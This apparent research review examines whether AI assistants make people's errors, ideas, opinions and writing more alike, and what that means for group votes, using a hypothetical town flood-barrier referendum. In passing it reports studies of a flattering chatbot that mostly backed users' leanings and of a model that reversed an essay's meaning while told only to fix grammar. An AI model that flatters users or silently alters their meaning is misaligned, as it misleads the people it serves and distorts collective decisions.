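A group of models can't all be wrong on the same questions more often than the most accurate model in the group is wrong. In the audit by de la Fuente and colleagues, for example, GPT-5.5 answered 89% of the English questions accurately and completely, so all six models failed together on at most 11%.

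Positively correlated errors can make a majority slightly more accurate. Sasahara and colleagues describe three advisers who are each right 70% of the time. All three are right on 50% of questions, exactly two are right on 30%, and none is right on 20%. Their errors have a correlation of about 0.52, but their majority is right 80% of the time, compared with 78% for independent advisers. Most of their errors fall on the questions that all three get wrong, and on the rest at most one adviser is wrong, so the majority is right.

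For the referendum, the relevant figure is how often enough assistants are wrong together to turn the vote. Suppose the residents in the newspaper example divide equally among three assistants instead, each right 90% of the time, and copy them as often as they copied their papers. As before, a large majority fails only when all three sources are wrong:

| What residents consult | Large majority wrong |
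|---|---|
| One assistant | 10% |
| Three assistants, latent correlation 0.6 | 2.2% |
| Three assistants, independent errors | 0.1% |

With realistic correlations, the town makes mistakes about 20 times as often with three assistants as it would if their mistakes were independent, but less than a quarter as often as it would with a single assistant. As in the example with two parties, if more than about 73% of the copiers used the same assistant, it could mislead the majority even when its rivals were right. Most American chatbot users already use ChatGPT, though many of them also use other chatbots.

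### How far the results carry over to newer models

| Study | Models tested | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Hundreds, including Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | Exam-style questions |
| Kohli | 9, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Relations between sentences |
| Manrique and colleagues | 15, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Colombian law |
| Li and Hai | 28, of which 20 are open-weight | Checking claims, mathematics and code |

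The error rates in these studies go out of date quickly. On the questions about Colombian law, accuracy ranged from 58% for Command R, a model from 2024, to 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tendency to fail together will probably last longer, since it appears in every group of models in the table. But the studies used different questions and measures, so they can't show whether the correlation has risen or fallen over time.

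Newer models will probably make fewer shared errors on well-documented questions. This is less certain for questions about a local referendum, where the assistants may all lack the same information. In most of these tests, the models could not search the web, as consumer assistants can. Searching would make errors less similar if each assistant found different pages, and more similar if they all found the same misleading one.

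### Similar answers to open-ended questions

Models can also give similar answers when none of them is wrong. Jiang and colleagues collected 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, such as to write a motto or a product description, and generated 50 responses to each from 25 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. They compared the responses using software that turns each text into a list of numbers and scores how similar two texts are, with a maximum of 1. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The researchers reported that responses to a request for a metaphor about time formed just two main groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

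Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the metaphor test with 15 mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and reanalyzed responses from 43 of the original models. They found one dominant image and many rare ones. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the new responses and 90.2% of the original ones, but weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the original ones. *Artificial Hivemind* was therefore wrong to describe two groups, but the models did concentrate heavily on one idea. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

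Schaeffer and colleagues' more important objection is to the reference point for the similarity scores. Jiang and colleagues used responses to unrelated requests, which score only about 0.1, but any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' study, 61% of pairs from the same model scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. Answering the same request therefore explains much of the reported similarity, but not all of it.

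Newer models still repeat themselves. Responses from the same model to the same request had an average similarity of about 0.8. Changing the request helps somewhat. When the researchers told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly increase.

Neither paper measures shared factual errors. Similarity can even be desirable, as when five assistants give voters the same correct polling date in almost the same words. But similar answers could also narrow a town's choices. If residents ask how to protect the riverside street, and every assistant compares barrier designs but none mentions moving the houses uphill, the town could overlook its best option even if each answer is accurate. Similarity scores wouldn't reliably detect this, because two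 answers can cover different options in similar language.

It is also unclear whether people would be more varied. "Time is a river" is an ancient metaphor, and a group of people might rely on it just as heavily. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to check by collecting a small sample of human responses online, but abandoned the comparison because they suspected most of the submissions came from language models.

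## Whether people who use AI come to write and think alike

Even if every assistant gave the same answer, residents could still use it differently. One might copy it, another might argue with it, and a third might develop her own idea from it. Researchers call a fall in the differences between people homogenization, and it can affect their wording, ideas, opinions or errors.

### Four kinds of homogenization

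Only errors enter the jury theorems directly. The other three can change the result of the flood-barrier referendum only by doing something further:

| What becomes more alike | What it would have to do to change the decision |
|---|---|
| Wording | Alter the meaning of what people write, or make copied views look like independent ones |
| Ideas | Keep a good option off the ballot, or leave out an argument that would have changed votes |
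| Opinions | Move enough people from the right side of the question to the wrong one |
| Errors | Nothing more, since shared errors don't cancel in a vote |

Opinions can converge without changing the outcome of a vote. Suppose residents' estimates of the yearly chance of a flood form a bell curve around 0.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Residents vote for the barrier if their estimate is above the break-even point of 0.6%, so it gets 69% of the vote. If an assistant halves the spread of estimates without changing the average, the barrier gets 84% and still wins. If the assistant instead lowers everyone's estimate by 0.15 percentage points, support falls to 40% and the barrier loses, although residents disagree as much as before. A study that measures only how far apart people's estimates are would miss this shift.

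Wording is hard to change without changing meaning, even though it seems the most harmless of the four. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked three models to edit 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. One student had written that America might not be ready for the cars because their advantages did not outweigh their drawbacks. A model told to correct only the grammar wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, yet kept the student's conclusion. If assistants did this to residents' letters, the council could misread the town's views even though no resident had changed their mind.

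### The argument from problem-solving diversity

The jury theorems take the options as given, but someone has to think of the best option before a town can vote for it. Lu Hong and Scott Page's 2004 theorem, often summarized as "diversity trumps ability", is about this search for the best option.

In their model, everyone agrees on how good each possible solution is. Each person has a fixed method that takes her from any starting solution to one at least as good, where she gets stuck. Group members then take turns improving on each other's solutions until nobody can go further. The theorem has three main conditions:

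- Nobody's method finds the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best, someone in the population can improve on it.
- One method is better on average than all the others.

Under these conditions, a large enough random group will almost certainly do better than an equally large group of the best individual performers from a much larger population. In such a population, many people share the single best method, so the top performers all use it and get stuck in the same places. The random group contains every method, so when some members get stuck, another can improve on their solution.

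Here is a small example with four plans for the riverside, scored by how well they would serve the town:

| Starting plan | Where an engineer ends up | Where an ecologist ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Bigger drains (40) | Barrier (60) | Bigger drains (40) |
| Barrier (60) | Barrier (60) | Wetland (70) |
| Wetland (70) | Moving the houses (90) | Wetland (70) |
| Moving the houses (90) | Moving the houses (90) | Moving the houses (90) |
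| Average | 75 | 67.5 |

Engineers are better on average, but two engineers are no better than one. An engineer and an ecologist together always reach 90. If they start with bigger drains, the engineer gets to the barrier, the ecologist turns the barrier into a wetland, and the engineer then sees that the houses could move.

Hélène Landemore used the theorem in 2012 to defend democracy. According to *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability* (Karge, 2025), she takes it to suggest that a diverse group of less competent people can generally outperform a group of experts, and therefore that democratic decisions are likely to be better than those of a few experts.

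The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. The result follows mostly from its conditions, which stipulate that copies of one person will get stuck and that the population as a whole won't. Thompson also argued that the random groups in Hong and Page's computer simulations succeeded because of their randomness, not their diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer defended the diversity interpretation in 2019. That same year, he, Patrick Grim and other colleagues showed that the simulation results depend heavily on the problem. When similar solutions tend to be about equally good, so that skill carries over from one problem to the next, groups of the best performers can outperform random ones.

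Even if the theorem is trivial, it describes something real, since people do get stuck in different places. The more serious difficulty for Landemore is that the theorem compares a diverse group with copies of one expert, whereas a real panel would probably include both an engineer and an ecologist. It also assumes that everyone ranks the plans the same way, which fails if people on the hill and people by the river disagree about what they owe each other. Defenders can reply that nobody knows in advance which kinds of expertise a problem will need, and that a large public is more likely than a small panel to include them. This is a good reason to consult widely, but it doesn't show that the public would decide better than a varied panel.

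Karge reports another criticism, from Schwartzberg, that the theorem ignores influences such as opinion leaders. Karge therefore builds a version for voting, in which a group is more diverse if its members are less likely to copy a leader. Suppose voters copy the leader 20% of the time and choose correctly 75% of the time when they judge for themselves. In Karge's model, lowering the copying rate to below about 15% raises the group's guaranteed minimum accuracy more than raising voters' own accuracy to 80% does. This result is rigorous, but it does not apply to how many ideas people have, because "diversity" here means only less copying.

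If the conditions of the original theorem held, AI could make every resident better at solving problems while making the town as a whole worse at it. Suppose the ecologists adopt an engineer's method from an AI assistant. Their average score rises from 67.5 to 75, but the mixed group that used to reach 90 now reaches only 75.

One remaining ecologist would be enough to prevent this if the others listened to her. If 20% of people can think of the missing step, a random committee of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one of them. If AI reduces that share to 5%, the chance falls to 40%. Among 1,000 residents, someone will almost certainly think of the step in either case. Losing ideas is therefore more dangerous for a small committee than for a town where anyone can make a proposal. Shared errors are more dangerous for large groups, as in the earlier voting example, where the assistant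 helped a committee of 11 but harmed a large electorate.

### Experiments on stories and brainstorming

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an early online experiment in which some writers of short stories had access to ideas from a language model. Readers rated these writers' stories as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writers were less creative to begin with. But the stories were more similar to each other than those that people wrote alone. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer gains from using AI while the range of stories shrinks.

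In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch (2025) also found that people who used ChatGPT came up with more similar ideas. They reanalyzed experiments by Lee and Chung, who had randomly assigned people to do creative tasks with or without ChatGPT, with each person submitting one idea. In one task, people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. The Mack Institute's *New in Nature* reports that 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users overlapped with others, while HR Dive reports that the ideas of people without it were all unique. Nine ChatGPT users independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

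These percentages don't show how many different ideas each group had. If 100 people suggest one idea each and every idea comes up twice, the overlap is 100%, but the group still has 50 ideas to choose from. The overlap would also be 100% if they had only two ideas, each suggested by 50 people. Overlap also rises with the size of the group, because there are more chances of a match. In the toy task, ChatGPT users were much more likely to duplicate each other, but the number of distinct good ideas would be a better guide to what a town might lose.

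### Arguments in public debates

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, studied something closer to a referendum campaign. They collected 1,039 short essays by people in 195 *New York Times* debates and 448 longer ones from 61 forums in the *Boston Review*, and had five models write 23,381 more on the same questions. In the *Times* debates, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In the *Boston Review*, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%.

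Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models wrote that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Only two of nine human writers made that argument. Others discussed religious purification, cultural differences, or advertising that exploits social anxiety.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Editors invited the human writers, presumably to get a range of views, so these writers may be more varied than ordinary residents. The researchers also reduced each model's essays to one representative argument before comparing the models, which removed any arguments that a model made only occasionally.

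Models' supporting arguments also varied less than people's. Among essays with the same main argument, 41.0% of people's supporting arguments were unique, compared with 9.1% of models'. People more often used specific cases, such as Hurricane Sandy in an argument about flood protection, while models tended to appeal to unnamed research or general principles. In the barrier debate, a resident could argue from memory of where the water came in during the last flood, an argument that models are unlikely to produce.

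The study compared model-written essays with human-written ones, so it can't show what happens when people write with AI. The closest case is residents who ask an assistant for an argument and submit it unedited.

### How variety falls as more people use one assistant

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, studied people working with AI. Participants wrote short stories or proposed hypotheses, for example about why stars might be disappearing from the sky. The researchers collected 50 answers to each of eight tasks in 11 different settings. In some settings people worked alone, in some they shared the work with a model, and in others the model's answer was left unchanged, as if people had copied it.

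To calculate how variety depends on the share of people who use AI, x, imagine picking two people at random. Let D₀ be the average difference between the answers of two people who work alone, D₁ the average difference between two AI users, and D₂ the average difference between one of each. The average difference in the whole population is then

(1 − x)²D₀ + x²D₁ + 2x(1 − x)D₂.

Here is what happens with invented values of 0.6 for D₀ and 0.2 for D₁:

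| Share of people using AI | AI users differ from others by 0.6 | AI users differ from others by 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In the first case, the first 30% of people to adopt AI cause only 9% of the total loss of variety, because two AI users rarely meet. In the second, AI adds answers that people wouldn't have thought of, so variety rises slightly before it falls. Seeing little homogenization today is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if nearly everyone used the same assistant.

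In the experiment, variety generally fell and average quality generally improved as adoption increased. Variety fell fastest when people copied the model. When the model suggested ideas and people wrote the final text, hypotheses were more varied than those of people working alone, and stories were only slightly less varied. When people supplied the ideas and the model wrote the text, both hypotheses and stories were less varied.

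More variety remained when the ideas came from the model, perhaps partly because the researchers measured variety with similarity scores. These scores reflect wording as well as ideas, so a model's usual style could make different proposals look more alike than they are.

Variety also held up better in most settings when the researchers used five models with a range of assigned personalities. With this mixture, variety in several settings peaked at intermediate levels of adoption, as in the second case in the table. But the researchers simulated the levels of adoption by mixing answers from separate groups. In a real town, people choose whether to use AI, and those who do may already be more alike, or less alike, than those who don't.

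### What happens to people's opinions

In another experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them had access to a model. Heavy use of the model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. But people chose how much to use it, and those without a firm view may have been happier to let it write for them. The essays are also an uncertain guide to what people believed, since someone who holds a view can still submit a neutral essay.

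Few studies measure how much people differ from one another after using AI. At least three experiments do, all from 2026, and only one is mainly about political opinions.

The clearest evidence of convergence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). About 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest, how much to give a stranger, or whether to support a policy. They first said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot for a few minutes or decided without one. The chatbot was flattering, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Even so, it brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who tried to predict the result, 82% expected people to move further apart.

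The convergence seems to come partly from the information the chatbot gave. People converged more when the chatbot stated more facts, and their accuracy improved slightly on questions with correct answers. This kind of convergence is good for a town, as long as the facts are right.

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) found no convergence in political opinions. They had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six models, either about policy proposals or, in the control group, about travel. Among people who discussed policy, the standard deviation of opinions rose by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, though this change wasn't significantly different from the control group's (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans barely changed. In earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals, where citizens discussed balanced materials in small groups, both the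 spread and the partisan gap had shrunk. People who talk to a chatbot instead of each other might therefore miss some of the common ground that group discussion would have produced.

These two results don't necessarily conflict. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between two groups, while Hewitt and colleagues measured the spread of everyone's opinions. If people within each group react differently to their conversations, the groups can move closer together without reducing the overall spread.

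*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) found that talking to a chatbot shifted people's values in the same direction without detectably making them more alike. The 200 participants advised strangers on personal dilemmas after either talking to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or reading a fixed AI-generated text. The chatbots had instructions not to recommend anything. Compared with the readers, people who talked to any of the three placed more weight on personal interests relative to social ones, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The shift had mostly disappeared by the next task.

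A common shift like this matters more to a vote than convergence. If 45% of residents supported the barrier and everyone's view moved toward it by 0.4 standard deviations, support would rise to about 61%. That would help the town only if the barrier was worth building. Nobody has shown that short conversations shift votes on local questions this much. A shift that fades within an hour would also matter only if people voted right away. But Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall differences between their six models' effects on opinions, so using different assistants might not protect a town from a common shift.

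What people do after they consult AI could matter too. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people discussed facial recognition and work requirements for Medicaid, the US health program for people on low incomes. The most extreme opinions within a group moved closer together in every condition, but most when members had prepared with an AI tool that prompted them to reflect. The tool didn't change which way opinions moved overall. That suggests it made people readier to learn from each other, though the experiment can't rule out that it gave them similar things to say.

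### Whether prompting and personalization can restore variety

One reply to worries about homogenization is that people can ask for variety. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch recommend varying the prompt, starting from human ideas and using several models. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that it would be "foolish not to try five models."

When Kim, Chang and colleagues asked each model for a set of essays that differed as much as possible, between 45% and 82% of the main arguments were unique, depending on the model. Gemini's arguments were more varied than the human writers'. But each model covered only about half of the distinct arguments that people had made. All five models together covered 74%. They covered 98% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 68% of those that just one person had made. Prompting for variety therefore works least well for rare arguments, which are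 the ones a committee is most likely to lack.

Abiri and Towfigh (2026) argue in *Epistemic Subordination* that prompting can't solve the problem because it lies in how developers build models. They say training makes the majority's way of understanding the world the default, and later adjustments change a model's output without changing that underlying view. They conclude that this narrows democratic debate and that the law should regulate training. Their essay offers no new data, and prompting recovered three-quarters of the human arguments, which suggests that models retain more variety than they normally show. The quarter that prompting missed fits their account better, although an argument that only one invited writer made needn't come from a minority culture.

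Personalization could preserve variety without any effort from the user. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, modeled writers who gradually adopt some of an assistant's style. Let λ be the weight that each writer ends up giving to the assistant's style instead of her own preferred one. If everyone uses the same assistant, the difference between any two writers shrinks to 1 − λ of what it would otherwise be. Retraining the assistant on their writing changes the style they drift toward but not how far apart they end up. If each writer has her own assistant, and ρ is the weight it gives to her writing as opposed to everyone's when it learns, the remaining difference is

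(1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ).

With λ = 0.5, writers who share an assistant keep half of their differences. They keep two-thirds if ρ is 0.5, and all of them if ρ is 1, because the assistant then learns only from its user and ends up writing in her own style.

Their model also suggests that people may give up more variety than they would like, because a writer gains from clear, standard prose but doesn't consider that her conformity makes everyone else's writing less distinctive. However, the model's numbers come from theory and simulation, and it covers only wording. An assistant could imitate each resident's style perfectly while giving them all the same flood estimate.

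If assistants personalized their opinions as well, they might preserve differences by dividing people along existing lines. Standard measures of variety could then be misleading. For example, a survey might place residents on a scale from 0 (against any flood protection) to 1 (for as much as possible). In a town where residents are spread evenly along the scale, two chosen at random differ by 0.33 on average. In a second town, where half are at 0 and half at 1, they differ by 0.5. The second town scores higher on variety, but its residents hold only two positions, and none of them supports a cheaper barrier or a wetland.

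Some evidence suggests that assistants adapt to their users. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people debated with a model that took the opposite side. The gap between their positions halved, mostly because the model's position shifted. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), 73% of people who discussed self-driving cars with a neutral-sounding chatbot that adapted to their views kept or strengthened their original attitude. That figure includes people whose attitude didn't change, so it doesn't show that the chatbot made anyone more extreme. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) found that, in simulated group discussions, models with access to a user's profile had the largest effect on opinions, while neutral models had the smallest effect and pulled people away from extremes.

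The best experimental evidence so far suggests that flattery doesn't drive people apart. When Conlon and Schwardmann told their chatbot to be more supportive of users' leanings, people converged less than with the ordinary chatbot, but they didn't end up further apart than people who had used no AI. Each conversation lasted at most four minutes, though, and the chatbot had little information about the user beyond which way she was leaning. An assistant with years of information about a user's politics might have a different effect.

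## How AI advice changes the accuracy of a group

People's answers can become both more alike and more accurate if the answers they move toward are good enough. When a group averages numerical estimates, a mathematical identity gives the exact combined effect of these two changes on the error of the average.

### The error of an average

The crowd's squared error, meaning the squared distance between its average guess and the truth, obeys this equation:

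crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the guesses.

The average squared error of a group's members equals the variance of their guesses plus the squared error of the group's average guess. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, notes that this well-known statistical result has recently become known as the diversity prediction theorem. The proof splits each person's error into two parts: the difference between her guess and the group's average, and the difference between that average and the truth. When the errors are squared and averaged over the group, the first part gives the variance and the second gives the crowd's squared error. The cross term vanishes because the differences from the average sum to zero.

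Suppose three council members guess how many homes a severe flood would reach. The true number is 100, and they guess 80, 110 and 125. Then they ask an AI assistant, and each moves her guess halfway toward its answer.

| | Separate guesses | AI answers 112 | AI answers 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 80, 110, 125 | 96, 111, 118.5 | 90.5, 105.5, 113 |
| Average guess | 105 | 108.5 | 103 |
| Average individual squared error | 375 | 159.75 | 96.5 |
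| Variance | 350 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Crowd's squared error | 25 | 72.25 | 9 |

An answer of 112 is closer to the truth than two of the three members' guesses, and following it cuts the average individual squared error by more than half. But 112 is further from the truth than the average of their guesses, so following it almost triples the crowd's squared error. An answer of 101 reduces both the individual and the crowd error.

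The direction of the AI's error matters as well as its size. After everyone moves halfway, the crowd's error is the average of its old error and the AI's error, with overestimates counted as positive and underestimates as negative. Any AI answer between 85 and 105 therefore helps this group. An answer of 90 is off by 10 but helps because it offsets the members' tendency to guess too high. An answer of 108 makes the group less accurate, even though it is off by only 8.

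Variety does not by itself make the average more accurate, even though the identity subtracts the variance. If the members had guessed 60, 110 and 145, the variance would be much larger, but the average would still be 105. Individual error would rise by the same amount as the variance, so the crowd's error would not change. Likewise, losing variety does not make the average less accurate unless the average itself moves away from the truth.

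Whether an AI answer improves a large group's average depends mostly on whether the members share a bias. If 1,000 residents guess without bias, with a standard deviation of 20, their average will typically be off by only about 0.6, so moving toward almost any AI answer would make it worse. If they all tend to guess 15 too high, adding more residents doesn't help, but moving toward an AI answer that is 12 too high would still improve their average.

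### When people see each other's estimates

Researchers already disagreed about how shared information affects crowds before people could ask chatbots for advice. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, had 144 students in Zurich estimate facts such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. The students sat in groups of 12 and answered each question five times. Between answers they saw the group's average, everyone's earlier estimates, or nothing, depending on the question. The researchers paid them for accuracy, not for agreeing.

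Lorenz and colleagues found that when students saw each other's estimates, their answers converged and they became more confident, but the group's error didn't fall significantly. The researchers concluded that even mild social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowds.

Becker objects that the identity supports a more favorable reading. If the variance fell and the crowd's error stayed about the same, the average individual error must have fallen too. Farrell's reanalysis of the data confirmed that it did. But this objection doesn't answer another concern that Lorenz and colleagues had. A council that asks 12 experts and gets 12 nearly identical wrong numbers will probably trust them more than 12 scattered numbers with the same average.

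In a 2017 experiment with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola, which forms a chapter of the dissertation, Becker found that social influence could also improve the group's average. This happened in networks where everyone had the same number of connections, because people whose first answers were more accurate changed them less. Suppose the three council members see their average of 105 instead of an AI answer. If they all move halfway toward it, the average stays at 105. But if the member who guessed 125 moves 80% of the way, the one who guessed 80 moves 50%, and the most accurate one moves 20%, the average improves to 103.5.

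In networks with one highly influential member, the group's accuracy depended on that member and was as likely to fall as to rise. The gain in the more equal networks may not be reliable, because Becker didn't find it again in a later experiment on financial forecasts, where groups converged on their original average.

Later work suggests that neither side was right in general. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) uses a mathematical model to argue that the group's initial diversity and accuracy determine whether influence helps. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* finds, in data from 2,885 people, that the effect depends jointly on how centralized the network is and how the initial estimates are distributed.

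The distribution of estimates is especially important in a referendum, where the result depends on the median voter, not the average. Suppose the barrier is worth building if the yearly chance of a flood is above 0.6%. The true chance is 0.7%, and five residents estimate it at 0.3%, 0.4%, 0.55%, 0.8% and 1.45%. Their average is exactly right, but three of the five estimates are below 0.6%, so the barrier loses. If they all move halfway toward the average, the middle estimate rises to about 0.63% and the barrier wins. Moving toward the average would mislead residents if a few wild overestimates pulled it far above the true chance. In the Zurich experiment, the average first estimate of Switzerland's population density was more than 14 times the true figure, while the median was about 30% too low.

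An AI assistant that most people consult is more like the influential member than a network of equals. It differs from both because it can bring in information that nobody in the group had, while a group that only exchanges numbers is limited to what its members already know.

The kind of information people share may also affect how often they are wrong together. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analyzed 1,894 forecasters in 281 teams. Pairs on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. Pairs with the same training were no more likely to be wrong together than pairs with different training. Forecasters may not have been assigned to teams at random, so something else could explain the first result. But the pattern suggests that residents' errors would be less correlated if an assistant taught them how to estimate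 a flood risk than if it gave them all the same number.

### Forecasters with AI assistants

The most direct test of how AI advice affects a crowd comes from Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*. In November 2023, 991 people made forecasts on six questions, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. The researchers randomly gave them one of three assistants:

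- a version of GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to follow the habits of very accurate forecasters;
- the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to ignore base rates, meaning how often similar events had happened before;
- for the control group, an older and weaker model that gave no forecasts.

Individual forecasts were 24% more accurate with the careful assistant than in the control group, and 28% more accurate with the biased one. To measure the crowd's accuracy, the researchers took the median forecast in each group. One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, had a large effect on the results, so they also reported them without it. Lower numbers are better:

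| Average error | Control group | Careful assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Group median, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Individuals, without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Group median, without the Bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

On all six questions, neither assistant made the crowd less accurate. The results were mixed, and Schoenegger and colleagues reasonably conclude that AI assistance doesn't consistently damage crowd forecasts.

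The last two rows, however, resemble the council example much more closely. With the Bitcoin question excluded, the biased assistant made individuals about 30% more accurate but almost doubled the error of their median forecast. When the researchers asked this assistant for its own forecasts, it overestimated on every question, by 13% to 471%, so people who relied on it would tend to err in the same direction. The careful assistant made both individuals and the crowd more accurate.

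Leaving out the Bitcoin question is reasonable because some participants seem to have confused the network's computing power with the price of a bitcoin, and the biased assistant may have helped mainly by leading people to enter much larger numbers. But the researchers decided to drop it after seeing the data, and five questions are too few to be conclusive. The control group also had an AI model, though a poor one, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without any. Today's assistants are far better than GPT-4 Turbo and can search the web, so the results for the careful assistant are more relevant to ordinary use than those for the biased one.

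### Whether AI has already affected a real crowd

Theodor Spiro looked for the same effect outside the laboratory in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, using data from Metaculus, a website that combines people's forecasts of events. He first asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and he concluded that the three behave almost like a single source.

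That figure probably overstates how much the models have in common. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. All three models' errors on a question therefore include the same outcome, which alone makes the errors correlate. If two people who knew nothing independently picked random probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and half of the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.86. All three models also overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

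Spiro then compared the Metaculus community's forecasts on 179 questions just before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and about three months later. The forecasts had moved toward the models' answers, but they had also moved toward the truth, as forecasts usually do when new information arrives, and the models' answers were often in the same direction. After adjusting for this, Spiro estimated that the community had moved 2.3% of the way toward the models' answers (95% confidence interval −2.7% to 7.3%).

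He detected no influence, but the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated. He calculates that a proper test would need around 500 questions. Metaculus is also an unlikely place to find such an effect. Its community forecasts had about half the squared error of the best of the three models, so its members had little reason to defer to them, and the site uses a median, which a few copied answers barely change. All three models also came out after the period he studied, so nobody on Metaculus could have consulted them in February 2023. The test could therefore detect AI influence only if the first version of ChatGPT gave similar answers.

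Spiro's most interesting but least certain result is that, before ChatGPT's release, the community's forecasts were biased in roughly the same subject areas as the models', with a correlation of 0.87 across five areas. Spiro takes this to mean that the models learned human biases from their training data. If so, asking an assistant would often confirm a mistake that people were already inclined to make. However, a correlation based on five points can easily arise by chance, and this one fell to −0.28 after ChatGPT's release.

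### How often people follow AI advice

In the opinion-leader model, an assistant's effect depends on the reliance rate, which can be observed only when a person and the assistant disagree. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best data on this. It combines ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and judging whether headlines were true. The AI was right in 77% of cases.

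When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they adopted its answer 20% of the time. The AI was right more often than wrong when it disagreed, so people switched in about 29% of disagreements overall.

People could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, and this would matter in a referendum. If voters copied an assistant 29% of the time whether or not it was right, then when it was wrong, a large electorate could reach the right decision only if voters who judged for themselves had a competence above 70%. If they copied its wrong answers only 20% of the time, a competence above 62.5% would be enough. Most of the earlier examples used a competence of 60%, so a widely used assistant could mislead such an electorate even if voters were as careful as the people in these studies.

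These rates may not apply to voters. In this analysis, people had already made a judgment when the AI disagreed with them, and people tend to stick with their first answer. A resident who asks an assistant about the flood barrier before forming an opinion might be much more likely to copy its answer. On the other hand, many people distrust chatbots on politics, and a resident with strong views about taxes might ignore the assistant.

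This gives residents a reason to form a judgment before asking. Someone who has written down her own estimate can see that the assistant's answer differs and look into why. Ignoring two-thirds of the correct advice also does little to reduce a large electorate's accuracy if people's own errors mostly cancel, though a small committee would lose useful information.

The benefit depends on people being right when the AI is wrong, but Berger and colleagues found that they often aren't. When one person correctly disagreed with the AI, a second person who judged the same case alone rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. Cases that an AI gets wrong seem to be hard for people as well. That limits how much human judgment can protect against AI errors, but it also limits the damage AI can do, because an AI can't make a majority wrong if it would have been wrong anyway.

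### Advice from several AI systems

A resident who asks several assistants can also see how much they agree. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied how 348 people used advice from panels of AI advisers. In the first of two studies, participants made predictions, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, then saw advice from one, three or five advisers and decided again. Each adviser was right 70% of the time.

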